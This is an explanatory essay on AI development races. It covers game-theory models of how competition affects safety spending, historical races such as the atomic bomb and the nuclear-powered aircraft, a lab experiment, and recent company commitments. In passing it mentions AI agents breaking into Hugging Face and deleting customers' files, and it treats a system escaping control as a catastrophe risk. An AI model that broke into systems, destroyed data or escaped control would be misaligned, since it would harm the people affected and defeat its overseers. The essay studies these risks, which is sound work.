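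Trust matters as well as openness. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that can stop permanently but suspect that their rival may be one that never stops. If this suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it is moderate, the firms may either stop immediately or race until disaster. Detecting a rival's stop faster can then backfire, because a firm that will soon know if its rival has stopped may prefer to let the rival go first. Still faster detection makes an immediate stop possible again.

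### How much faster competition makes the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the effect of competition. Its model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A larger share ends the period sooner, but leaves less time for the safety research that makes every later system less dangerous.

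Each company gains in two ways by finishing sooner. It collects its rewards earlier, and it has a better chance of winning a prize for commercial leadership. It also counts only a third of the danger that its research adds, because in the model the rest falls on the other two. A company will accept another month's delay only if this lowers the total hazard of catastrophe by at least

N·r + κ(N − 1)π,

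where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start helps and π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. With Gan's numbers, this comes to about 0.083, or roughly an eight-point reduction in the chance of catastrophe if the hazard is small. A common rule that bound all three companies equally would count the whole danger and ignore the prize, since one of them will win it anyway. The required reduction is then only r, or 0.0025.

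| Who sets the pace | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four competing companies | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three competing companies | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two competing companies | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| A common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three companies, if a head start doesn't help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
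| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Under the common rule, the companies would almost stop capability research. The period would still end after 69 months because Gan assumes computing power keeps doubling every six months, so even a tiny share of it is eventually enough for a lot of research.

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs to the model. Gan took both, along with the number of companies, from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan assumed the 50% research share, the growth of computing power, the discount rate and the size of the prize, then chose the value of κ that would make three racing companies spend 50% on research. So the model shows how much more slowly the companies would go under a common rule if the assumed race were accurate, but not whether a real race would take 18 months or be driven by competition.

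In the model, the share of the gap between 75% and 6% that comes from the contest for the prize depends on what changes first. Removing the contest while each company still ignores most of the danger it creates lowers the chance of catastrophe to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If each company must first count all the danger from its own research, removing the contest closes only 39% of the original gap. The average of the two is 65%. The order matters because the two forces reinforce each other, and a company that ignores two-thirds of the danger has three times as much reason to chase the prize.

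If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 44% of a much smaller gap. If the chance is below about 12%, no value of κ fits the assumed race, because companies would spend more than half their computing power on research even without a contest. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are only 5% to 10%, though Gan argues that the figure for a full-speed race should be higher than these general estimates.

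The case for slowing down also depends on safety research making progress in the meantime. If it made none, delay would only mean spending longer with dangerous systems. In Gan's model, racing companies would then not choose to slow down, and a common rule would not require them to.

One careful company makes a limited difference. If one of the three cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. Requiring extra safety work is partly self-defeating because the companies respond by doing more research. If every company had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the companies would raise their research share to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. For the same reason, Gan does not expect the race to slow under the White House Accord of September 2026, which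 asks for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

Gan finds that publishing everything would work as well as the common rule. If each company shared its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, so hurrying wouldn't help any of them win the prize. Each company's research would also speed up all the others, so each would have to consider all of the danger its research created. The companies would then choose the slower pace without being told to.

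This requires companies to reveal how their systems work, which goes much further than the openness about capabilities in the other models. A rival can use a published method to catch up, whereas a benchmark score only shows how far behind it is. Real releases also come late and leave a lot out. Gan notes that companies can keep some research private and that foreign rivals can read what they do publish. The result is therefore weak evidence about today's open-weight models.

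### Adding doubt about the prize

All the models so far assume that powerful AI can be built. Armstrong and colleagues' model is simple enough to extend to teams that aren't sure of this. The extension below was derived for this reference and is not a published result.

Suppose every team thinks that the prize exists with probability q. If it doesn't exist, no team wins and nothing dangerous gets built. Safety still costs speed, but it now costs money too. Full safety costs k, as a fraction of the value of a successful win, and a safety level of s costs k·s. A team's expected payoff is

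q × (its payoff if the prize exists) − k·s.

If a team that doesn't know its own capability lowers its safety slightly, it gains q·s·e/μ from the better chance of winning and saves k, but loses q/n from the greater danger, all per unit of safety given up. These balance when

s = (μ/e) × (1/n − k/q).

If safety only slows a team down, k is zero and q disappears from the formula, because the expected gain from the prize and the expected loss from a disaster are both proportional to q. A team that thinks the prize has a 10% chance of existing therefore takes the same precautions as one that is certain it exists. If safety also costs money, teams pay for it whether or not the prize exists, so teams with more doubt spend less on safety.

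The table shows the results for two teams with μ = 1, e = 1 and, where safety costs money, k = 5%.

| Both teams' q | Safety level if it costs only speed | Safety level if it also costs money | Chance of disaster if the prize exists | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 45% | 55% | 55% |
| 50% | 50% | 40% | 60% | 30% |
| 20% | 50% | 25% | 75% | 15% |
| 10% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 10% |

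The last two columns cover safety that costs money, and the final one assumes that the teams are right about q. Under that assumption, disaster is less likely overall when q is low, because there is less likely to be a powerful system that could go wrong. But if the prize does exist, the teams that doubted it are the least prepared. An outsider who thinks AGI is much more likely than its developers do should therefore worry more than they do about their precautions.

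Doubt has a stronger effect on whether players race at all. In Tan's example, a player who is sure the prize exists would rather lead than follow if it is worth more than $25 billion. If q is 20% and the cost of deploying is still certain, that threshold rises to $125 billion, and the value at which leading becomes profitable rises from $125 billion to $225 billion. Players race at a loss between the two thresholds, a range that is $100 billion wide in both cases.

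It also matters what teams doubt. The calculations above concern doubt about whether anyone can build the system. If teams instead doubt that a lead would be decisive, a rival's success harms them less, but an uncontrolled AI is just as dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this doubt is equivalent to lower enmity. If two teams each saw a 50% chance that a lead would be decisive, they would raise their safety from 50% to 100%, provided that safety measures only slowed them down.

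### A sceptical rival

A team's own doubts about the prize can lead it to spend less on safety, but a rival's doubts may lead it to spend more. A rival that doesn't expect to find a prize should put less money into the race, which eases the pressure on the team and lets it be more careful. But a sceptical rival also has less reason to spend money on safety, and in this model skimping on safety makes a team faster, so the pressure may not ease after all.

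Suppose one team, the believer, is certain that the prize exists, while the other, the sceptic, puts q at 20%. Each knows the other's view and isn't persuaded by it. The table, also derived from the same model, shows what happens as the sceptic's lower spending reduces its capability.

| The believer's rival | Believer's safety level | Rival's safety level | Chance of disaster if the prize exists |
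|---|---|---|---|
| Another believer | 45% | 45% | 55% |
| A sceptic with no loss of capability | 41% | 34% | 63% |
| A sceptic whose capability is lower by 0.2 | 45% | 25% | 65% |
| A sceptic whose capability is lower by 0.5 | 59% | 18% | 58% |
| No rival, because the sceptic stays out | 100% | – | 0% |

A sceptic that spends as much as before on capability makes the believer less careful, because the sceptic has given up some safety and is now harder to beat. If the sceptic's capability falls by 0.2, a fifth of the whole range, the pressure on the believer returns to its earlier level, and only a larger fall makes the believer more careful. Even with a fall of 0.5, the race is slightly more dangerous than one between two believers, because the sceptic still has about a 41% chance of winning and has taken few precautions.

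The outcome is safest by far when the sceptic stays out. The believer then has nobody to beat (last row), so it chooses full safety, which eliminates the danger in the model. A half-hearted competitor makes the race more dangerous than no competitor would, and can make it more dangerous than a committed one would.

In race models, disagreement about whether superintelligence is feasible can calm the race, and a sceptical company that leaves reduces the danger. But a sceptical company that stays for the revenue, or because it fears a rival will succeed, may continue its research while treating expensive protection against superintelligence as a waste of money.

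### Danger without a prize

The extension assumes that nothing dangerous gets built if the prize doesn't exist, which is too simple for AI. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were not superintelligent, and a system could cause a serious accident or help somebody carry out an attack without giving its developer a decisive lead.

Suppose that unsafe systems cause ordinary accidents whether or not the prize exists, and that full safety would save a developer h in damages, lost customers and repairs. The net money cost of safety is then k − h rather than k. If h is 10% of the value of a win and k is still 5%, safety more than pays for itself. When q is 100%, 50%, 20% or 10% for both of two competing teams, they now choose safety levels of 55%, 60%, 75% and 100% respectively. Teams with more doubts are more careful because they have less reason to hurry for the prize but just as much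 reason to avoid accidents.

So the effect of doubt depends on who bears the losses from accidents. If accidents harm other people and the developer never has to compensate them, h is close to zero and sceptics again spend less on safety than believers.

The effect of competition on safety depends on the kind of accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead AI companies to invest heavily in preventing many types of accident, because preventing them is hard to separate from improving the product. Companies neglect the prevention of rare catastrophes because it doesn't reliably give them an advantage over competitors. A sceptical company might therefore be good at stopping its agents from deleting customers' files but poorly prepared for a system that escapes control.

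Each developer also has less reason to be careful when unfinished or losing systems are dangerous too. Emery-Xu and colleagues study a version of their race in which the loser's safety affects the chance of disaster. If the two states don't know their own capabilities, their precautions matter equally, and each regards the other's success as no better than a disaster, they choose half as much safety as they would if only the winner's precautions counted. This is because each state's precautions now protect its rival's victory as well as its own, and it gains nothing from protecting its rival's.

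In the newer models, danger arises even without a prize. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk begins as soon as capability gets ahead of safety, and in Gan's it builds up throughout the takeoff period. Doubt about a decisive lead can therefore slow the race without making companies less worried about catastrophe. In Gan's main case, the prize makes up half of what the companies stand to gain. If they thought it had only a one-in-three chance of existing, its expected share would fall to a quarter. According to Gan's figures for a prize of that size, they would cut capability research from 50% of their computing power to about 8%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%.

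## Past races for breakthroughs that were in doubt

Four past races can be roughly compared with the models. During the Second World War, the United States and Germany looked into an atomic bomb before anyone knew whether one would work. The United States and the Soviet Union then tried to power aircraft with nuclear reactors. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union had to respond to an American missile shield that its own scientists doubted. In 1989, laboratories rushed to reproduce nuclear fusion at room temperature.

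### The atomic bomb

Germany had a head start. Its scientists were the first to split uranium, and its army set up a research programme soon after the invasion of Poland in September 1939. According to PBS's *Nazis and the Bomb*, the physicist Werner Heisenberg had calculated by the end of that year that a chain reaction might be possible and could drive either a reactor or an enormously powerful explosive. Walker (1990) argues in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* that this was a real weapons programme and that the people running it knew what they were doing.

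The Americans had good reason at first to worry about a German atomic bomb. Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt in August 1939 to urge an American programme, and Roosevelt approved one in October 1941. Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, finds it hard to imagine the United States spending so much on such a futuristic weapon without credible reports of the German project.

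By then Germany was about to drop out. Early in 1942 the army withdrew from the project to concentrate on weapons it could use soon. Wild World of History's *Why Didn't Germany Get the Bomb?* reports that only about 70 scientists were working on fission by midyear. Heisenberg told the armaments minister, Albert Speer, that a bomb could not be ready before 1945 even if he got everything he had asked for. According to the Nuclear Museum, Speer was reluctant to raise the subject with Adolf Hitler. Small-scale research went on, but Germany never built anything like the American factories.

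The main German doubt was about time. For Germany, the end of the war was like the final date in Reinganum's model.

The Manhattan Project began in the summer of 1942, so nearly all of its work took place after the feared race had largely stopped. At its peak it involved 130,000 people. *Are you really in a race?*, a forum essay about mistaken races, puts the project's spending at 0.4% of American GDP in its most expensive year. Effort rose because the early work succeeded, most notably with the first chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942. The project also paid for two kinds of bomb, one using uranium and one using plutonium, and both worked.

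The Manhattan Project's leaders kept fearing a German bomb because they didn't know that Germany had stopped trying to build one. Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* describes how General Leslie Groves, the project's head, ordered the Alsos Mission, an intelligence operation to find out how far the Germans had got. The Germans knew just as little about the American project. When Heisenberg, by then a prisoner in England, heard about Hiroshima, he said "I don't believe a word of the whole thing" (DW's *Why didn't the Nazis beat Oppenheimer to the nuclear bomb?*).

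Whether better intelligence would have stopped the project depends partly on the scientists who wanted a bomb only so that Hitler wouldn't be the only one to have it. The earlier game between two doubters can represent them, with one change. Suppose a player gains nothing from winning, is 90% sure that the prize exists, and would lose 400 if the rival won. Racing costs 10 and halves the chance of that loss. The player should then race if there is more than about a 6% chance that the rival is racing too. A scientist who thought this way would have stopped only if almost certain that Germany had given up, as Joseph Rotblat was when he left the project.

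The Manhattan Project continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, so fear of a German bomb can't have been the only motive by then. *Are you really in a race?* suggests that the scientists' mistaken belief that they were racing Germany brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. That is a guess, since the war with Japan and the rivalry with the Soviet Union could have given the United States other reasons to hurry.

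### The nuclear-powered aircraft

A bomber with a nuclear reactor could in theory stay in the air far longer than one that burned fuel. The US Air Force began studying the idea in 1946, well before the Soviet programme got going. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), examined the results in 1963. GAO's *Review of the Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program* puts the total cost at $1.04 billion over 15 years. No aircraft ever flew on nuclear power. (Garthoff (2016), in *Swallow and Caspian Sea*, gives a cost of about $7 billion, which is probably the same spending in later prices.)

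Whether a nuclear-powered aircraft was feasible depended on what it had to do. In January 1956 engineers ran a jet engine on the ground entirely on heat from a reactor, which showed that nuclear jet engines were possible. A useful bomber was much harder to build, because the reactor needed heavy shielding to protect the crew. The Air Force wanted one in service by 1963 that could make a supersonic dash to its target. The government cancelled that plan in December 1956, when the predicted aircraft had become too heavy and its supersonic range too short.

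The programme then switched back and forth between reactor research and plans for a bomber, without the steady decline in effort seen in models where a search keeps failing. In March 1955 a group of Pentagon advisers thought a practical nuclear aircraft more likely than they had nine months before. By late 1956 other advisers doubted it, in 1958 the Air Force was planning a slower bomber, and in July 1959 the programme went back to research. This pattern looks more like Balmaceda's model, in which a firm's confidence rises and falls with noisy results.

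The Pentagon's research director, Herbert York, complained in July 1959 about "attempts to find short cuts to early flight". Only a small part of the roughly $900 million spent so far had gone into developing a high-performance reactor. Much of the rest had paid for engine machinery, buildings and tests of how tyres and oils withstood radiation. York's office thought the programme was still at least four years from an aircraft that could "just barely fly".

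In the models, a firm that rushes pays more to finish sooner. Here, haste probably delayed success, because the programme bought things it would need only if the reactor worked. GAO found $17 million worth of facilities that the programme had hardly used or never used for their intended purpose. A planner who doubted that the aircraft was possible would have worked on the doubtful part first.

The programme also paid for two engines. General Electric's heated air by passing it straight through the reactor, and Pratt & Whitney's used liquid metal to carry the heat to the engine. GAO put the cost of General Electric's approach at about $563 million and Pratt & Whitney's at about $280 million. The designs were different enough that one could work if the other failed, but both needed a reactor and shield light enough for the aircraft to compete with an ordinary bomber, so funding a second engine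 gave less protection against failure than it seemed to. The uranium and plutonium bombs also shared a premise, which proved true, that a runaway chain reaction would explode.

#### How each side encouraged the other

The Soviet Union did have a programme, and the American one had helped to revive it. Between 1955 and 1957 the US Air Force made 47 flights to test shielding, carrying a small reactor that did not power the aircraft. Garthoff, a former CIA analyst, reports that Soviet intelligence interpreted one of these flights, in December 1955, as an important step towards a nuclear bomber. Soviet work on nuclear aircraft had not been a priority until then.

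This is the encouragement effect that Choi described. But the step was small, since carrying a reactor is much easier than flying on its power.

Americans drew even bolder conclusions from less evidence. On 1 December 1958 the magazine Aviation Week reported that the Soviet Union was already flight-testing a nuclear-powered bomber. Nine days later, President Dwight Eisenhower said that no intelligence supported the story. In 1959 Garthoff interpreted for a visiting Soviet delegation, whose leader told him privately that the Soviet Union had a programme because "it would be foolish not to", but that he didn't know how far it had got.

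*1958*, a recent look back by Aviation Week, calls the magazine's report a hoax that helped to extend American funding for a few more years. GAO's chronology suggests a more limited effect. The Pentagon had refused to pay for flight tests just before the story appeared, and refused again the following July. Fear of the Soviet Union may have saved the programme from cancellation, but it did not lead to a finished aircraft.

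Between 1958 and 1961, eleven national intelligence estimates discussed a possible Soviet nuclear aircraft. In eight of them the Air Force, which wanted an American one, added a dissent saying that the Soviet Union might succeed sooner. Garthoff finds that the estimates followed American doubts about the American programme more closely than they followed news of the Soviet one. A government that relies on a project's supporters to assess a rival project is likely to overestimate the rival.

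#### Two exits in one year

President John F. Kennedy cancelled the programme on 28 March 1961. He told Congress that the chance of building a militarily useful aircraft in the foreseeable future was "still very remote", and that a first experimental flight would cost at least another $1 billion. His reasoning is close to the stopping rule. The prize had also become less valuable because long-range missiles could now do much of the bomber's job.

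That summer the Soviet Union flew its own test aircraft, carrying a reactor that did not power it. The shielding problem proved too great, and the Soviet programme also ended.

Soviet leaders could have learned something from Kennedy's announcement, as a firm does from its rival's exit in Moscarini and Squintani's model. But both countries had the same trouble with shielding and both had working missiles, so they could easily have reached the same decision separately. American intelligence learned little from the Soviet exit. In July 1963, two years later, it said only that the Soviet programme might have been cut back or cancelled.

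### Cold fusion

In March 1989 two electrochemists at the University of Utah, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, announced that their palladium electrodes in heavy water had produced far more heat than any chemical reaction could explain. They suggested that hydrogen nuclei were fusing at room temperature. Under conventional physics, fusion needs temperatures of many millions of degrees, according to Scientific American.

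The university held a press conference before other laboratories could check the work. It had reason to hurry, because a group at Brigham Young University, also in Utah, was studying similar cells.

If the claim was true, the prize was a new source of energy, and testing it cost very little compared with building a bomber. Laboratories rushed to repeat the experiment. In June the Department of Energy (1989) collected results from its own laboratories. One laboratory, Sandia, had run Utah-type cells for up to 45 days and found no heat, tritium or neutrons, the main signs of fusion. Other experiments at Sandia registered some neutrons, but the laboratory judged these to be false positives.

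The department had also asked a panel of outside scientists to assess the evidence. The panel visited six laboratories, held five public meetings and studied at least 114 articles and other communications, according to ARPA-E's *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports* (2021). In its July draft, the panel called the evidence for a new nuclear process "not persuasive" and advised against special research centres (Los Angeles Times' *Advisers Urge Halting Federal ‘Cold Fusion’ Research*). In its final report, the Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (November 1989), the panel still found no convincing evidence but was open to further work through the usual funding channels.

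Interest boomed and collapsed within eight months, much as it does in Hussain's model when many firms enter a race and fail at once. A scientist who expected a careful repetition to detect a real effect would have lost confidence quickly.

A believer could answer that the effect appears only under rare conditions, so each failure proves little. This may help explain why a few people carried on. The possible prize was also huge and the experiments were cheap, so even someone with very little confidence could have reason to continue. When the department looked at the subject again in 2004, its reviewers found the claims no more convincing than before. Physics Today's *Cold Fusion Gets Chilly Encore* (2005) reported that only a few researchers were still working on it.

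Google later paid for another attempt at cold fusion. Curtis Berlinguette and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2019 that they had found no evidence of it, although they thought the materials involved deserved more study.

Duplication was useful in this case because a single laboratory's result might come from a faulty instrument. Even a planner would have paid for several repetitions. The laboratories also shared their failures, so later researchers could decide whether another attempt was worthwhile. The nuclear aircraft, by contrast, took 15 years to abandon. Much of the difference comes from its slower and more expensive experiments, but the physicists of 1989 also had no secret rival to worry about.

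### The Strategic Defense Initiative

President Ronald Reagan announced in March 1983 that the United States would develop a defence against Soviet missiles. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), often called Star Wars, included research on lasers and particle beams to destroy missiles in flight. It never produced a workable defence (Podvig, 2013).

Soviet scientists were sceptical early on. A commission led by the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, which draws on the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior Communist Party adviser on the defence industry, reports that the Soviet government approved two large research programmes to match SDI in July 1985. One was mainly for ground-based defences and the other for space weapons. The government aimed to have the necessary technology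 by 1995 in case the country needed it, but did not commit to deploying anything.

This resembles the sceptic who joins a race as insurance, but Podvig's documents point to another motive. Defence ministries used SDI to win money for projects they already had. The space programme, for example, included the Mir space station. Because the programmes contained so many old projects under new names, their size is a poor measure of how much the Soviet Union did in response to SDI.

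Westwick (2008), in *The strategic offense initiative?*, argues that Soviet leaders, besides fearing a missile shield, feared that orbiting lasers able to destroy missiles might also strike targets on the ground almost without warning. Mikhail Gorbachev wrote to Reagan in June 1985 that the United States was really developing a new offensive weapon. American physicists who briefed the State Department the next year agreed that such weapons were technically possible, but thought them much less effective than nuclear missiles.

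The two sides disagreed about what the prize was as well as whether it existed. A Soviet leader could expect the shield to fail and still fear what else the research might produce. In a race model, that leader would assign a low q to the shield but face a large possible loss from other results of the research.

#### A cheaper answer

The matching programmes soon ran into trouble. Their showpiece was an 80-ton spacecraft called Skif-DM, a step towards a laser that could attack satellites. The 1985 decision brought its launch forward to 1986, even though this meant sending up little more than a mock-up. By the time the spacecraft was ready, the government was trying to negotiate limits on weapons in space, so it cancelled the weapons-related experiments on board. Skif-DM finally flew in May 1987 but failed to reach orbit.

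In March 1986, Gorbachev asked his advisers, "Maybe we shouldn't be so afraid of SDI?" That October his government asked for ways to defeat an American shield instead of copying it. Engineers proposed missiles that would spin to spread a laser's heat, or finish their powered flight sooner. One design gave a missile up to ten second stages, so that it would quickly split into many targets. Podvig describes most of these projects as relatively cheap and based on proven technology. The Soviet Union never put the missile countermeasures into service, but knowing that they would work gave its leaders more confidence to negotiate arms reductions.

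Most race models leave out this option, because their players can only race or stay out. In the earlier game, a sceptic with a q of 5% who would lose 400 if the rival won expected −17.5 from racing and −20 from staying out. If the sceptic could instead spend 5 on countermeasures that cut the loss to 100, the expected payoff would be −10, which is better than either, so being able to make a rival's prize less valuable reduces the need to win it.

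Some of SDI's supporters had hoped it would persuade the Soviet Union to stop investing in missiles. Podvig found that it had the opposite effect, and the Soviet Union began several new missile projects in the mid-1980s.

### Mistakes about the prize and mistakes about rivals

A country can waste money on a race because it overestimates its chance of success or because it overestimates its rival. The four cases contain both mistakes, in different combinations.

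| | Beliefs about feasibility | Beliefs about the rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Atomic bomb** | The Americans rightly thought it possible, and the Germans rightly thought theirs would come too late | The Americans wrongly thought Germany was still racing |
| **Nuclear-powered aircraft** | Supporters in both countries were too optimistic about a useful aircraft | There was a Soviet programme, but some Americans thought it far more advanced than it was |
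| **Cold fusion** | Fleischmann and Pons were almost certainly wrong | Other laboratories really were trying |
| **SDI** | Soviet scientists were rightly sceptical | The Americans really were trying, but Soviet leaders suspected them of seeking an offensive weapon |

A country's own experiments tend to correct its mistakes about feasibility, as they did with the nuclear aircraft. But they do not show what a rival is doing, so a mistake about a rival can last until someone finds out.

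*Are you really in a race?* describes other cases. A few years before the "missile gap" that followed Khrushchev's boasts, there was a "bomber gap". American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500. The Soviet Union had 30 of its new M-4 bombers in 1956 and built only 93 in total.

In the 1970s the Soviet Union made a similar mistake about biological weapons. President Richard Nixon had announced in 1969 that the United States would give them up, and it did. Soviet leaders assumed the Americans would cheat on the treaty banning such weapons, and at least partly for that reason they built the largest biological weapons programme in history. So announcing a halt may not end a race if the rival can't verify that the work has stopped.

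Countries also underestimate their rivals. The United States expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but the Soviets tested one in 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

Mistakes about a rival should matter most to people who doubt that the prize exists. In the game with a loss of 400 and a gain of 100 for winning, a believer with a q of 90% would race even without a competitor. A sceptic with a q of 5% would race only if the rival was more than two-thirds likely to be racing. A false report that a rival has entered could therefore change the sceptic's decision, but not the believer's.

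### How far the comparison goes

Four cases can't show how often countries make these mistakes. People remember these races because they produced a terrible weapon, an expensive failure, a scientific scandal or a dispute between superpowers. Historians have less reason to write about rivals who looked into an idea and quietly dropped it. *Are you really in a race?* also chose its main examples because they were mistakes.

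The doubters also look wiser in hindsight. If Germany had built a bomb in 1944, American fears of a German bomb would now look like foresight. What people wrote before they knew the outcome is more reliable evidence. York criticised the nuclear aircraft programme almost two years before its cancellation, and Velikhov's commission doubted beam weapons while SDI was still new.

*Are you really in a race?* warns that Western experts might support an all-out sprint to AGI because they wrongly believe that China is sprinting. Its hypothetical project would cost about $84 billion a year. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together expect to spend more than eight times as much on capital projects in 2026, although much of that spending serves ordinary customers. The past cases can't settle whether the United States and China are now racing for superintelligence, because that depends on their current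 policies.

Revenue is the biggest difference between AI and these earlier races. The nuclear aircraft's only customer was the government, which had to keep funding the program and could cancel it with a single decision. A search for superintelligence that pays for itself might not end so clearly.

Sales also make it easier to judge a rival's abilities. Anyone can test an AI model on the day of its release, whereas the Americans had to send the Alsos Mission into Europe to learn about the German bomb program. A mistake like the bomber gap is therefore less likely, though still possible with models that companies keep to themselves. Sales don't reveal what a company is aiming for, however.

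## Evidence that competition makes developers cut corners

The past races show that fear of a rival can raise spending. Showing that this fear makes developers careless is harder, because companies rarely announce that they skipped a safety test to save time, and developers who are in no hurry also have accidents. For AI, the evidence comes from an experiment with volunteers and from what the companies did in 2026.

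### A race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online to play as rival technology companies. They analysed the choices of 338 players in 172 pairs.

In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points each round, with 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The game ran for at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

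Only winners risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the game. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A winner who had chosen it in half the rounds faced half that risk.

| Maximum risk | Players | Unsafe choices, from the second round on | Expected points from choosing Unsafe exactly once |
|---|---|---|---|
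| 10% | 97 | 64% | 109 |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 103 |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 99 |

The last column is a simple calculation, not a published result. It assumes a nine-round game against a rival who always chooses Safe. A player who also chose Safe every time would get 59 points.

The researchers had planned to compare the 60% and 90% groups, and found practically no difference between them (0.03 standard deviations). Players in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe more often than players in the other two groups, by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect. But 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% and 43% of the other groups, so the lower risk may not fully explain the difference. A separate test of how much risk each player liked to take did not predict their choices.

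The last column suggests why the maximum risk had so little effect. Because even the smallest lead won the race, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, one Unsafe round was enough to take the whole prize from a careful rival, at a risk of 10% or less.

The rival's last move predicted players' choices better. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe too more than doubled. This may partly reflect pairs in which both players were already inclined to take risks. In an analysis that allowed for such differences between pairs, the effect on players who had just chosen Safe was less than half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance.

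The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe development, as the paper's title claims, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of switching to Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again. The researchers did not plan any of these tests in advance and warn against reading the results as cause and effect.

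The rules also gave losing players a reason other than fear to choose Unsafe. Unsafe paid more in every round, and players who expected to lose the race didn't have to worry about a setback, though a real company that is behind can still cause an accident.

Every player in the experiment had a rival, so it can't show whether people take more risks when they compete than when they work alone. One player's setback also couldn't hurt the other, whereas the results of Armstrong and colleagues, Tan and Gan depend on shared danger. Finally, the prize was certain to exist. An experimenter could test the effect of doubt about the prize by telling some pairs that it might be worthless and comparing them with people who had no rival.

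### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models unless it had adequate safeguards in place. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

Anthropic blamed a "collective action problem", meaning that all developers might gain by being careful together but none gains by being careful alone. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

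The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, meaning one able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one, until it has a strong case that the model is safe. But the promise applies only in certain circumstances, such as when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or when every competitor that has one can already make a strong case for its own safety. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

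A promise to be careful if everyone else is makes sense in a trust dilemma, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where a company does better by racing even if its rivals are careful. Anthropic's promise to delay while it is ahead makes it resemble the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which is only as careful as it can be without losing its lead. Anthropic says it will stop delaying once it no longer believes its lead is significant. The top models score almost the same on Epoch AI's index, so Anthropic may rarely have a large enough lead for the promise to apply.

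Anthropic's reasoning also contains something like Tan's saviour premium. The company thinks the world is safer with a careful developer at the frontier, so it thinks its own absence from the frontier would be dangerous.

This is the clearest case of a company naming competition as its reason for weakening a safety commitment. But Anthropic might have changed the policy anyway, and blaming rivals is more flattering than saying it wanted to keep selling. Anthropic also wrote that it could not yet specify which tests would show that a model had become dangerous, or which safeguards would then be enough. A fixed promise is hard to keep under those conditions, even without rivals. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, argued in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that such policies were meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, and that the policies can do this without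 being ironclad.

Anthropic dropped a promise about what it would do if it lacked a safeguard, but it did not drop any safeguard. In the same document it took on new duties, including a public report on risks every three to six months. So the change is good evidence that competition affects what a company will commit to, but weaker evidence that competition makes it cut corners.

### Employees describe the pressure

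In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to work out ways to slow AI development. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,386 signatures. The signers include Amodei and Kaplan of Anthropic, Pachocki of OpenAI, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Shengjia Zhao of Meta. They wrote that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

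These people have seen the pressure from inside, and many of them help decide how their companies respond to it. But they were asking for government help, so they had a reason to stress what companies can't do alone. They also described pressure to go fast but gave no example of a safety measure anyone had skipped.

John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he had signed partly to help create common knowledge that developers might need to coordinate. Such common knowledge could matter a lot in a trust dilemma but would achieve little in a prisoner's dilemma.

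### Agents that got out

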